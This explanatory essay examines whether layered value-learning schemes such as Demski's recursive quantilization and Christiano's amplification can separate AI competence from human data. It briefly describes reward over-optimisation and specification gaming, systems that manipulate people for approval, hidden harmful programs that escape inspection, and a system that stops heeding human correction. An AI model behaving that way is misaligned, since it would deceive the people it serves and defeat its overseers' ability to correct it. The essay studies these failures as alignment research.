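# Can value learning separate an AI system's competence from human-derived data?

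## Competence, value learning and three ways to depend on human data

Value learning means training an AI system to infer what people want from their behaviour, judgements or statements. Developers then don't have to write the system's aims by hand, a task in which people tend to leave out things they care about. According to *Value Learning*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia, Daniel Dewey suggested the idea in 2011. Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score how good each outcome is) rather than a single aim fixed in advance. It assigns each function a probability based on what it has observed, then chooses actions using the average of the functions, weighted by those probabilities.

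Some later proposals stack value learning in layers. The system learns what people want, then how to learn what people want, then which ways of searching for answers are safe. People supply the data that starts the process. Such a scheme might eventually produce competence that doesn't depend on that data, or learning from people at every layer might make the dependence permanent.

Competence is the ability to find outputs that achieve any given goal. If a client asks a competent bridge-design system for the lightest steel bridge that spans 200 metres and carries a 40-tonne lorry, it finds a very light one. It would do equally well if asked for a bridge that collapses under the first lorry. Value learning is the separate attempt to find out what people want, such as whether the town would pay extra to keep its view of the river, for instance by showing residents pairs of drawings and recording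 which they prefer.

Choices like these are hard to interpret. Residents who pick a slender bridge over a heavy one may like its looks, or they may wrongly believe that it costs less. Many different values can fit the same behaviour, a problem that de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls underdetermination in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He adds that people care about far more than they ever get a chance to show. The residents have never shown how they feel about a bridge that hums at night, for example, because the town has never had one. He proposes inferring values from other values, so a system that knows the residents want to sleep can work out that they would object to the hum. His argument is philosophical, and he gives a formula for the inference but does not train a system to use it.

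Human-derived data is anything in training that people produced, such as text, demonstrations, labels or ratings. It also includes the outputs of models trained on these, for example a drawing by a program trained on engineers' archives. A physics simulator is a different kind of source because, although people wrote it, it calculates the load at which a new bridge fails without anyone having to draw or judge that bridge first.

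A system that searches for a good bridge design also needs a base distribution, which is the probability distribution over outputs from which it searches for good ones. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summary of work by Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For bridges, such a distribution would give high probability to girders and arches and very low probability to a deck of woven glass. A base distribution can also come from a computer that varies shapes at random, without starting from an engineer's drawing.

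### How developers make a current model

Most of today's systems begin with pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then runs on into fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, each output is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as a program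 that compares a mathematical answer with the known one. An AI system that designs bridges, for example, could be trained on scores from residents' ratings of its drawings or from simulated load tests.

The mix of these ingredients has changed quickly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 instruction examples, most of them written by hand. Tülu 3, a 2024 open model that Lambert worked on, used about a million, most of them generated by other models. The generated examples are still human-derived, because the models that generated them had learned from human text. Reinforcement learning has grown too. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Lambert says its share of computing at leading developers has risen since.

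Human ratings are expensive. Lambert estimates that a single comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a reinforcement learning run needs a score for every output. Developers therefore train a reward model, which gives each output a score that stands in for human preference. They collect pairs of outputs, ask people which of the two is better, and adjust the model so that its scores predict the answers. They usually assume that the probability of a person preferring the first output equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. If one bridge scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first 73 per cent of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore rank bridges against each other but don't show whether any of them is good enough to build.

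Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower process. In the classic form, a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" network gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher would have picked. In a newer form that Lambert describes, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. Suppose a program spends a week testing a million variants of one bridge in a simulator. A fast model that learns from many such weeks might propose a comparable bridge in a second. How much the fast model relies on human data depends on the slow process. If the teacher learned from engineers' archives, then in effect the student did too, even if it never processed an engineer's drawing, but not if the week of tests started from random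 shapes.

Any score that training pushes up is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it measured when it is optimised hard. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give the example of a student who revises from past exam papers, so that the marks become a worse guide to knowledge of the subject as they rise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, two of which apply directly to bridges. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so part of the top-scoring bridge's score is due to error. In the extremal kind, the search leaves the range in which the correlation held. For example, residents' taste may be a fair guide to quality among ordinary bridges but a poor one among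 shapes that nobody has built.

The harm from over-optimising a measure depends on the measure's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies, and that more optimisation can make the outcome worse when very large errors are not very rare. Over-optimisation also occurs in practice. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of them. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert regards over-optimisation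 as unavoidable wherever the score comes from a learned model. A simulator is a more reliable target, but it can be over-optimised too. If it omits wind, for example, hard optimisation could produce bridges that stand only in still air.

### Origin, ceiling and authority

A system can depend on human data in at least three ways. The first is origin, meaning that the system first learned its ability from such data. The second is a ceiling, meaning that human data limits what the system can do. The third is authority, meaning that the system needs human input to establish what counts as good. Debates often conflate these, but a system that designs bridges can depend on people in any one of these ways and not in the others.

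Suppose the system first learns from an archive of engineers' bridge designs, then spends months varying them in a simulator to find designs that carry a fixed load with the least steel. It may end up with bridges lighter than any in the archive. Its ability came originally from human designs, but the archive no longer limits it, and the simulator's results determine how the designs rank. People still control the task because they chose the goal, but they no longer judge the designs.

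Human data can limit a system even if its competence did not come from that data. Suppose a second system learns bridge design from simulator trials alone, with no drawings, and its owner then restricts it, for safety, to designs that engineers might plausibly draw. MIRI describes a human-based distribution as pointing an agent toward safer and more predictable strategies, which is what this owner wants. Simulated load tests still rank the candidates. The system can design stranger and lighter bridges, but the archive of human drawings now fixes its base distribution, so it never considers a design with zero probability under that distribution, however good the design is.

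If the owner lifts the restriction and asks the residents which bridge they want, authority is the only form of dependence on human data left. The system's ability came from the simulator, and the residents' answers don't limit which structures it can find. But load testing can't show whether they would rather have a footpath or a lower bill. Greater competence may even increase the need for their input because, as de Font-Reaulx points out, a system that can influence more outcomes has to represent people's values accurately for more outcomes.

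People can have authority over what counts as good while supplying little data. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to compare pairs of answers, for less than a cent per comparison on Lambert's figures. The people who write the principles rate almost no answers themselves. However, the judging model learned from human text, so human data also enters by that route, and Lambert expects that feedback from models will never fully replace human ratings.

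Nearly every current language model began with human text. Whether this limits a model to the competence of the people who wrote the text depends on what the model takes from it. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, notes that a method aimed at imitation can at best match human performance. Ambitious value learning, as he defines it, uses human behaviour to work out what people care about, and a more capable system then pursues that better than they could. A system trained on an archive of bridge designs could therefore outperform the engineers if it inferred what they were trying to achieve instead of copying what they drew. Shah's definition assumes unlimited computing power and data, and he doubts that ambitious value learning is the right target in practice.

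Lambert discusses a milder version of the ceiling claim, which he calls the elicitation theory. On this theory, pretraining fixes most of a model's potential, and later training mainly draws it out. He thinks this probably holds only where later training is light, and not for leading models, whose developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Three positions

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski (2020) treats human data as a starting point that the layers of his learning scheme, recursive quantilization, can go beyond. The opposing view is that every layer still needs human input, however many layers there are. Kumar and Garrabrant argue instead for building competence without human models, which are components that predict or imitate human behaviour, judgement or preference.

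## How a layered scheme learns values, and how it means to go beyond its human data

With value learning, developers don't have to write down a system's aims, but someone still has to write the rule for inferring values from people's choices. If the rule treats every choice as evidence of what people value, the system will learn their mistakes along with their preferences. Equating their values with the feedback they give would be worse, because the system could score well by manipulating them.

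The system could learn that rule too. People could watch residents choose between bridges and label what each resident wanted, and the system could learn from the labels how choices reveal values. But it would then need a rule for learning from labels, and labellers make mistakes as well. Abram Demski, who was a researcher at MIRI when he wrote *Learning Normativity* in November 2020, thinks each such step gains something but leaves a new rule to specify one level up. He asks whether a system could learn at every level at once.

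If each level learned separately, an endless stack of levels would need endless teaching. Demski therefore wants a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations helps a system both to guess what residents value and to choose between methods of guessing.

Demski calls the learning target normativity, meaning correct behaviour in the loose sense of "should". His main example is how children learn a language. They hear speech full of mistakes, adults correct them unreliably, and teachers give them rules that have exceptions. Nearly every child still learns correct English, even though none of these sources defines it.

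### The quantilizer and its bound

Demski built his scheme from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 for systems whose value function is only roughly right. A quantilizer has a base distribution over outputs, a value function that ranks them, and a fraction q. It keeps the top-ranked outputs that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, then picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

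Suppose a program trained on engineers' archives can produce 1,000 bridge designs, all equally likely, and the value function scores lighter ones higher. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random among the ten lightest. A maximiser would always choose the lightest, which may be light because of a fault that the value function doesn't detect. An agent that accepted any design below a target weight might be no safer because, as MIRI notes, it could meet the target by building a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer will seldom do that if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution.

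The random pick limits the harm that a quantilizer can do. Let D(a) be the probability of output a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The outputs that survive the cut have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to bring the total back to 1. An output that straddles the cut gets less than that, and everything below the cut gets zero. So, for any cost c(a) that is never negative:

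Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every output a

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The first line is a lemma in Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019). Multiplying both sides by the cost and summing over all outputs gives the second line. A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing from the base distribution.

Suppose the cost is 1 if a bridge causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. If one design in a million from the base distribution is catastrophic and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The risk is that high only if every catastrophic design ranks in the top 1 per cent. The bound holds even if nobody knows which designs are dangerous. But it weakens as the search gets harder and q shrinks. Once q is as small as the base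 distribution's own probability of catastrophe, here 0.000001, the bound is 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on cost does better on the value function. If no output may have a probability above D(a)/q, a system does best by giving the highest-ranked outputs that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

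The guarantee holds only if people supply a base distribution that is already fairly safe, and put everything important either into the value function or into the behaviour that the base distribution copies. According to *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the same mathematics, the guarantee for the outcome as a whole also fails if an action's unstated effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. Ordinary human actions might then look harmless on average only because the good and bad effects cancel, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. In that case, exact imitation of the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

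Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated score was a poor guide to the real aim. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and a system trained on the score alone leaned until it fell over. Carey's quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and in all three tasks they achieved the real aim better than systems trained on the score alone. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, which was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments were small, but their results fit the theory, which limits how much worse than people a quantilizer can do and doesn't guarantee that it will do better.

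### From one quantilizer to a tree of them

Taylor's bound assumes that somebody can supply a safe base distribution. Demski's first sketch of recursive quantilization started from the case where nobody can, so the system has to learn one by searching for a distribution that fits people's feedback. Searching hard for this distribution runs into Goodhart's law, just as searching hard for a bridge design does. Demski therefore gave the search to another quantilizer, which needs its own safe base distribution, and so on up the levels. The lowest level contains bridge designs. The next contains distributions made up only of designs that the value function judges correctly, and the one above that contains distributions over those distributions.

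To keep the stack manageable, all the levels would share one learned distribution, something like the human idea of a way of doing things that isn't fishy. The system would start with very broad assumptions about what was safe, so it would hardly optimise and would mostly ask people questions. Demski offered this as a loose idea and doubted that people could give useful feedback even a few levels up.

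*Learning Normativity* turned the sketch into a formal model. The model's basic object is a compact program that Demski later named a question-answering system, or QAS. A QAS can supply an answer to the task, such as a bridge design. It can also supply a value function for judging other QASs, a base distribution of QASs to search, or a value for q. In the November model, a quantilizer takes its value function from one QAS, its base distribution from another and q from a third, and produces a new QAS. All of a quantilizer's settings therefore come from QASs that earlier quantilizers picked.

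Demski then looked for a stationary distribution, one that another round of quantilization leaves unchanged. Similarly, after a deck of cards has been shuffled enough times, another shuffle doesn't change the odds of any order. Unlike a shuffled deck, each QAS has three parents, so its history is a tree. A tree one level deep starts from three randomly drawn QASs, a tree two levels deep from nine, and a tree ten levels deep from 59,049.

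Many stationary distributions are useless or dangerous. A population of QASs that each gave top marks to QASs like themselves could keep reproducing itself even if its bridges were bad. People therefore have to steer the process towards a good distribution, and in Demski's model they do this by influencing the starting distribution. The system considers many possible starting distributions and works out where each leads. When people object to a QAS, the system lowers the probability of every starting distribution that tends to produce it. This would take a vast amount of computing, since the only known way to find out where a starting distribution leads is to build a large tree from it and run it many times.

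In return, people can give feedback at any level. They can reject a bridge, correct the value function that ranked it, or correct how the system judges value functions. Because one QAS can examine another's code, they can also give process feedback, which is feedback on how a system reached its answer. Demski thinks some faults are visible only in that process. For example, a system that wins approval by manipulating residents may produce answers that look fine, even though its reasoning reveals the manipulation.

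Demski graded the model against nine criteria he had set for learning normativity. Some of them refer to a loss function, a rule for scoring errors that does the same job as a value function with the sign reversed.

| Criterion | What it requires | Demski's verdict on the November model |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | The system can learn even though any one piece of data may be wrong | Not addressed directly |
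| Uncertain feedback | People can give feedback that is only probably right | Missing, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | The system can revise its view of what feedback means | A big failing |
| No perfect loss function | No level depends on a score that is safe to optimise fully | Very largely met |
| Learning at all levels | Every level learns, and none stays fixed | Very largely met |
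| Between-level sharing | Lessons from one level carry over to others | Largely met |
| Process-level feedback | People can judge how the system reached an answer | Largely met |
| Whole-process feedback | No part of the system that adapts is exempt from such judgement | Partly met |
| Learned generalisation of process feedback | A judgement about one piece of reasoning carries over to similar ones | Largely met |

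He considered the lack of reinterpretable feedback the most serious problem. Developers had to decide in advance how each remark would change the probabilities of QASs, and those rules then stayed fixed. The system could learn about learning in some respects, but it couldn't use that knowledge to reinterpret its feedback. If it later learned that people judge badly just before lunch, for example, it couldn't discount the ratings it had received at noon.

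The starting distribution was the other weak point. It might contain harmful programs that pick innocent-looking but dangerous QASs for the next layer. Those programs could do their damage and then disappear from later layers, so people who inspected the stationary distribution would find nothing to object to. People could delete harmful programs from the starting distribution one at a time, but no part of the system chooses its members, so the system would learn no general lesson from the deletions.

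### The December version

Demski published a revised scheme the following month in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. It has an ideal form, with unlimited computing power, and a practical form that uses distillation to keep the cost down. The practical form works like this:

1. People supply a base distribution over QASs and a value function that scores them.
2. A quantilizer uses this pair to select QASs, which gives a new distribution.
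3. Distillation trains a fast model to produce QASs with roughly the same probabilities.
4. The system draws two QASs independently from the fast model. One supplies a value function and the other a base distribution.
5. A quantilizer uses the new pair to select QASs, distillation follows, and the cycle repeats until another round changes nothing.

Because the draws are independent, a QAS never judges itself. Demski hopes that a QAS from a separate branch will catch mistakes that another one misses. He has no new proposal for choosing q and suggests either keeping it fixed or asking another QAS for it.

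The new scheme handles reinterpretation by letting value functions become more sophisticated from layer to layer. The first one converts explicit ratings into a score and ignores everything else people say. Suppose a resident gives a bridge two points out of five and adds, "Lovely, but my street will flood." The first value function would record only the low rating. A value function from a later QAS could infer that the resident likes the bridge and wants better drains.

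This freedom is risky because a system that can reinterpret feedback can also explain it away. Demski therefore added two requirements that are in tension. The system must be able to reinterpret feedback completely, but people must always be able to correct the system. His solution is to apply the crude value function to all the feedback at the first layer. If people see the system do something stupid, they add an objection to the data, and the first round of selection then rules out QASs that behave that way. The system uses more careful interpretations of the feedback only at later layers.

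This works fully only if all the feedback is available at the start. When people add more, the ideal procedure is to add it to the same pool and restart training, so that the first layer interprets the new objections as literally as the old ones. Demski accepts that constant restarts would cost too much. In the practical version, which goes without them, he sees a serious risk that a half-trained system could become sure that people were mistaken about something important and stop responding to them.

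### Where the human data enters

People supply the first base distribution, the first value function, and a large set of questions with human answers. Demski expects this question set to provide most of the first-round QASs' general knowledge of the world, so the scheme's initial competence is human-derived. If a first-round QAS can design a sound bridge, for example, that's largely because people have answered questions about loads, steel and rivers.

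People also label QASs. They examine the code of a QAS and mark it "ok" or "bad", or watch it run and mark individual steps in its reasoning. The QASs learn to imitate these inspections when they evaluate one another. An inspector might reject a QAS that ranks bridges by predicting which sales pitch will win over the residents, even if the bridges are good. These labels are meant to teach the system which ways of reasoning are acceptable, and they teach it almost nothing about bridges.

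From the second round onwards, QASs supply the value functions and base distributions, so people don't have to take part in each selection. But every later value function still uses the whole pool of human feedback, and the layers change only how the system interprets it. Of the three kinds of dependence, the scheme aims to remove only the ceiling. Human data remains the origin of the system's competence and keeps its authority at every layer.

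People supply data more than once, and Demski expects that most of the data on how to evaluate QASs may come from people who watch the intermediate results and respond to problems. He pictures training as movement on a chart, with human input on one axis and the number of layers on the other. Adding layers with very little human input produces nonsense. A moderate amount of input might put the system on the right track, but might also produce a highly capable system with harmful aims. Adding layers would lead reliably to a good result only above some higher level of input. Demski doesn't know what that level is, so the seed of human data might have to be very large.

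### Why the data might be only a seed

The case for going beyond the data starts from the fact that people can often recognise better work than they produce. A writer who makes grammatical mistakes can correct many of them on a second reading, so the corrected draft is better training data than the first. Demski points out that people could also recognise a superhuman writer by its perfect spelling, clearer arguments and more accurate general knowledge. Children sometimes become better at these things than the teachers they learned from.

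The same holds for reasoning. People know that they judge badly when tired, lose track of long arguments and favour conclusions that suit them. A system that only imitated them would copy these faults. In recursive quantilization, people can describe the faults, and the system can then favour QASs that avoid them. It can use anything else people say about better reasoning in the same way. The favoured QASs may detect further faults that nobody described, and they help choose the next generation.

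Demski applied this when Rohin Shah asked what would happen if people could give no useful feedback above the fifth level. Demski supposed that the limit came from working memory, since few people can think clearly about judgements of judgements of judgements. A system that copied human performance at the sixth level would then copy people's confusion. He would instead train the system to reason as if it had received the feedback people would give if they had more working memory, provided people agree that more working memory improves reasoning.

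Feedback at one level can also affect the others. Suppose an inspector corrects a judgement at the third level. The correction counts against QASs that make the same mistake. A QAS is a compact program that must handle every level, so the flawed part probably does harm at other levels too. The correction also serves as an example of good judgement at the fourth level, where a QAS must evaluate third-level judgements. A fifth-level judge should then approve of fourth-level judges who would have made that correction. Some advice, such as a warning against manipulating people, applies directly at every level.

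This is a good argument that a system can surpass imitation of the people who trained it. It gives less reason to expect competence in areas that the data doesn't cover. Better reasoning can extract more from an engineers' archive, for example by noticing that two accepted rules about steel contradict each other, but it can't reveal how a new alloy behaves after forty winters if nobody has measured that. Demski wants QASs to train on large amounts of data, as ordinary machine learning systems do, and some of this could come from instruments rather than people. The new knowledge would then come from the instruments, and the layers would provide ways of using it that people accept.

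The need for human acceptance may limit the system's competence. A powerful system might find concepts that predict bridge failures well but that no person understands. If people require reasoning that they or their approved successors can check, the system may have to do without those concepts. Demski replies that this would happen only if no reasoning that people accept, even after many rounds of improvement, could justify using them. He argues that no reliably aligned method could use them in that case. If he is right, recursive quantilization is no more limited in this way than other reliably aligned methods, but it could still be less competent than a system that nobody has tried to align.

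### Schemes that keep a person at each step

Demski's December version borrows its structure from Paul Christiano, who had already proposed a way to build from human judgement towards something better. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH and considers it the best precise definition he has of a person's enlightened judgement.

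HCH can work if each Hugh divides a hard question into easier ones. To prove a theorem, he might ask for proofs of three smaller results and combine them, while the copies he asks divide their tasks further. HCH does nothing useful if each Hugh passes the question on unchanged. Like Demski's November model, it can have more than one stable solution. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes each Hugh into passing it on. Christiano agreed that the method wouldn't rule out bad solutions by itself.

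How much HCH could achieve depends on how far people can split up hard problems. One questioner asked Christiano about a version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. The questioner replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. If understanding has to build up in a single mind over months, extra copies with a day each may not help much.

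Nobody can run endless copies of a person, so Christiano proposed iterated amplification as an approximation. A person answers questions with help from several copies of a model, and the model learns to imitate this team's answers. Copies of the improved model then help the person in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this form imitative amplification. The team has to be only slightly better than the model alone, because the model catches up each round and the next team uses the improved model.

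Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the idea on five small computing tasks. In one, the model had to predict where an item ends up when a fixed rearrangement of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. To find the item's place after 32 repetitions, a questioner can ask for its place after 16 and then where 16 more would take it. A short program generated these questions in place of a person, and a second model learned to imitate the program so that the main model could train on many more examples.

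The method solved all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called on the questioning program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. The model became competent at these tasks after receiving only a way to divide up questions and some basic facts. This is the best experimental evidence here that layers of training can add to what the teacher supplies directly. But the program always divided the questions correctly, and the model received true answers to the most basic ones. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can divide up interesting real problems.

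They also explain why a person has to stay involved. Ordinary self-improvement works well in a game like Go because the rules determine who has won. But when a town compares two transit plans, only human judgement determines which is better. The aim is implicit in how the person chooses the smaller questions and weighs the answers, for instance when deciding how much disruption a lower fare is worth. Even if a learned model of the person does most of the choosing and weighing, as the second model did in the experiments, it has to keep learning from the real person because the answers it must respond to keep changing.

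Christiano later proposed learning the prior, which extends this approach to bodies of evidence too large for anyone to read. A prior is a set of beliefs held before seeing the evidence. A neural network has a prior of sorts built into its design and training method, and Christiano worries that it may draw conclusions from new cases that no sensible person would. His remedy is to search for a piece of background text Z that makes the following sum as large as possible:

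log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

In the case of bridges, each x could be the description of an old bridge and each y the year it failed. Z might be a few pages on how steel weakens under repeated loads. Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds those pages before seeing the records, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person would assign to the recorded year if they took the pages as true. The sum runs over all the records. A model learns to predict the person's judgements, so the search can cover millions of bridges even though the person looks at only a few, one at a time. For larger problems, Z could grow into a library, and amplification would help people use it.

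Learning the prior separates the sources of competence more cleanly than recursive quantilization does. The failure records are measurements, and the system can learn things from them that no engineer knew. Humans supply the standard for what counts as a reasonable conclusion from the records. But the system applies that standard to every candidate text and every record, so each step of the search uses human judgement or a model of it.

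Demski thinks Christiano's approach may be safer than his own because people make the ultimate decisions about how to use the system's abilities. But he thinks it may also limit those abilities, since everything depends on how well people divide up problems. Christiano notes that a version of HCH built on a learned predictor can't be more capable than the predictor, and he suspects it would be less capable. A cautious Hugh makes the system safer but weaker, for example if he refuses to run large searches whose results he can't check.

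One reply to Demski was that his layers amount to advice for the people inside HCH, who could read a list of common human errors before starting work. Demski doesn't think this is enough, because safety in HCH depends on people following restrictions that nobody has fully written down, and they would have to do so without losing too much ability. Recursive quantilization would instead learn such restrictions from feedback and improve them over time. If people concluded that HCH was the ideal way to reason, the system should come to approximate HCH, and if they found something better, it should move to that. The human data would guide how the system improves without tying it to one way of reasoning.

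### The improvement that each layer needs

The scheme assumes that each layer is better than the one before, but Demski gives no proof or experiment showing this. Nothing in the scheme guarantees recovery from a bad layer. A poor value function can lead a quantilizer to pick a poor QAS, which then supplies the value function or base distribution for another quantilizer. Demski hopes that better value functions will detect dangers that earlier ones could only hedge against, so that risk falls fast enough from layer to layer to keep the total small. He says it isn't clear how to argue that it would.

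Even at the first layer, the bound on risk may offer no protection. Suppose only one QAS in a billion from the human-supplied distribution is both capable and committed to the right values. The quantilizer then needs a q of around one in a billion to find it. Demski expects that for every such QAS there are many others that are just as coherent but have different values, and that most of those would be catastrophic. If so, the probability of catastrophe in the base distribution is greater than q, and the bound allows a risk of 100 per cent. To avoid this, people would have to supply a base distribution in which good QASs are already fairly common, so much of the work would have to be done before the first layer.

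In a comment on his own essay, Demski suggests starting from one good QAS and considering only small changes to it. Good QASs could then be rare overall, as long as few small changes were catastrophic. He would also require each new QAS to beat its predecessor on several measures, including estimated risk of catastrophe, and stop the process when no such QAS could be found safely. But it is hard to define a small change. A QAS might differ from its predecessor in only one answer, but that answer could lead the next generation to adopt different values. And the risk estimates come from earlier QASs, so an error by one of those QASs could let a dangerous successor through.

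These repairs need a starting QAS that is already competent and trustworthy. Demski grants that building one may require solving the problem the scheme is meant to solve, in which case the layers would be unnecessary. He thinks they could still be useful if developers first align a series of moderately capable systems by other means and then use one of those as the starting point. By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong foundation. He continued the wider project in later essays, which he collected as *Pointing at Normativity*.

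## The case that every layer still needs human input

One view is that adding another layer to a value-learning system only changes what people have to supply. They no longer have to state their values, but they have to say how to infer values from choices, or how to tell a good method of inference from a bad one. Demski hopes that with recursive quantilization, people would supply a large seed of data and some corrections, and the layers would improve on both. Some arguments that every layer still needs human input apply to all systems that learn values, and others only to Demski's scheme. Most are about who has the authority to decide what counts as good, and don't settle how competent the system can become.

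### Behaviour doesn't determine values

Many value-learning methods rely on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a rule that scores each action in each situation) from people's behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that more data can't remove one basic limit on this method.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including skill, bias and confusion. Applying p to R gives the policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only π and has to find a p and an R for which p(R) = π.

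According to their theorem, every reward function passes this test. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes an observer who knows the person's whole policy and can predict every choice.

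Mindermann and Armstrong describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour, including that of a resident who always votes for a slender bridge rather than a heavy one.

| Planner | Reward for slender | Reward for heavy | Bridge that would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: votes slender whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: votes for the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Slender |
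| Anti-rational: votes for the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Heavy |

With two bridges, only three preferences are possible, and these pairs cover all of them. More believable stories also give the same results. The resident may copy her neighbours' votes without caring which bridge wins, prefer the look of the slender one, or want the cheaper one but have the prices mixed up.

Caution can't protect a system that can't tell these cases apart. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to build a bridge worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Choosing between the bridges by coin toss would reduce the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong apply Everitt and colleagues' general version of this result. Whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

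Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore asked whether simplicity could pick out the right pair. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a pair can also produce the policy with one short extra step, which applies the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, which makes them about as simple as a pair can be. The indifferent pair needs only the policy and a zero. The greedy pair needs the policy, an instruction to reward whatever the policy does, and an instruction to pick the highest reward. The anti-rational pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added.

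Simplicity also gives a system little reason to prefer the resident's values to their exact opposite. If a reward function and planner together describe her values and biases correctly, reversing the signs of both gives a pair that predicts the same votes and is about as simple.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. For instance, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. This part of the case is weaker, because if people's behaviour comes from values and biases, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the correct one. But it isn't clear that the shortest program would divide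 neatly into values and planning. Even if it did, the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer. Under the usual rule that each extra bit halves a program's probability, five extra bits would make the opposite of the resident's values 1/32 as probable as the values themselves.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who has made a mistake, but a system can't learn them from observed behaviour alone. Demski accepts something close to this in *Learning Normativity*, where he says people's behaviour carries a lot of information about norms but isn't enough to learn them from.

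### Assuming the planner, or learning it

The usual response is to assume a planner, often one in which people choose better options more often than worse ones and make random mistakes. This assumption leads to the same formula that reward models use. The results can be useful. Rawat and Rust, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

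Even with this planner, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If residents choose the slender bridge 80 per cent of the time, scores of log 0.8 for slender and log 0.2 for heavy reproduce their choices exactly, whatever the residents were trying to achieve. The planner may also be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that nobody can realistically eliminate either problem, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

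In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learnable planner was only approximate, which reduced accuracy far more than learning improved it. They recommended combining data with what people already know about human biases.

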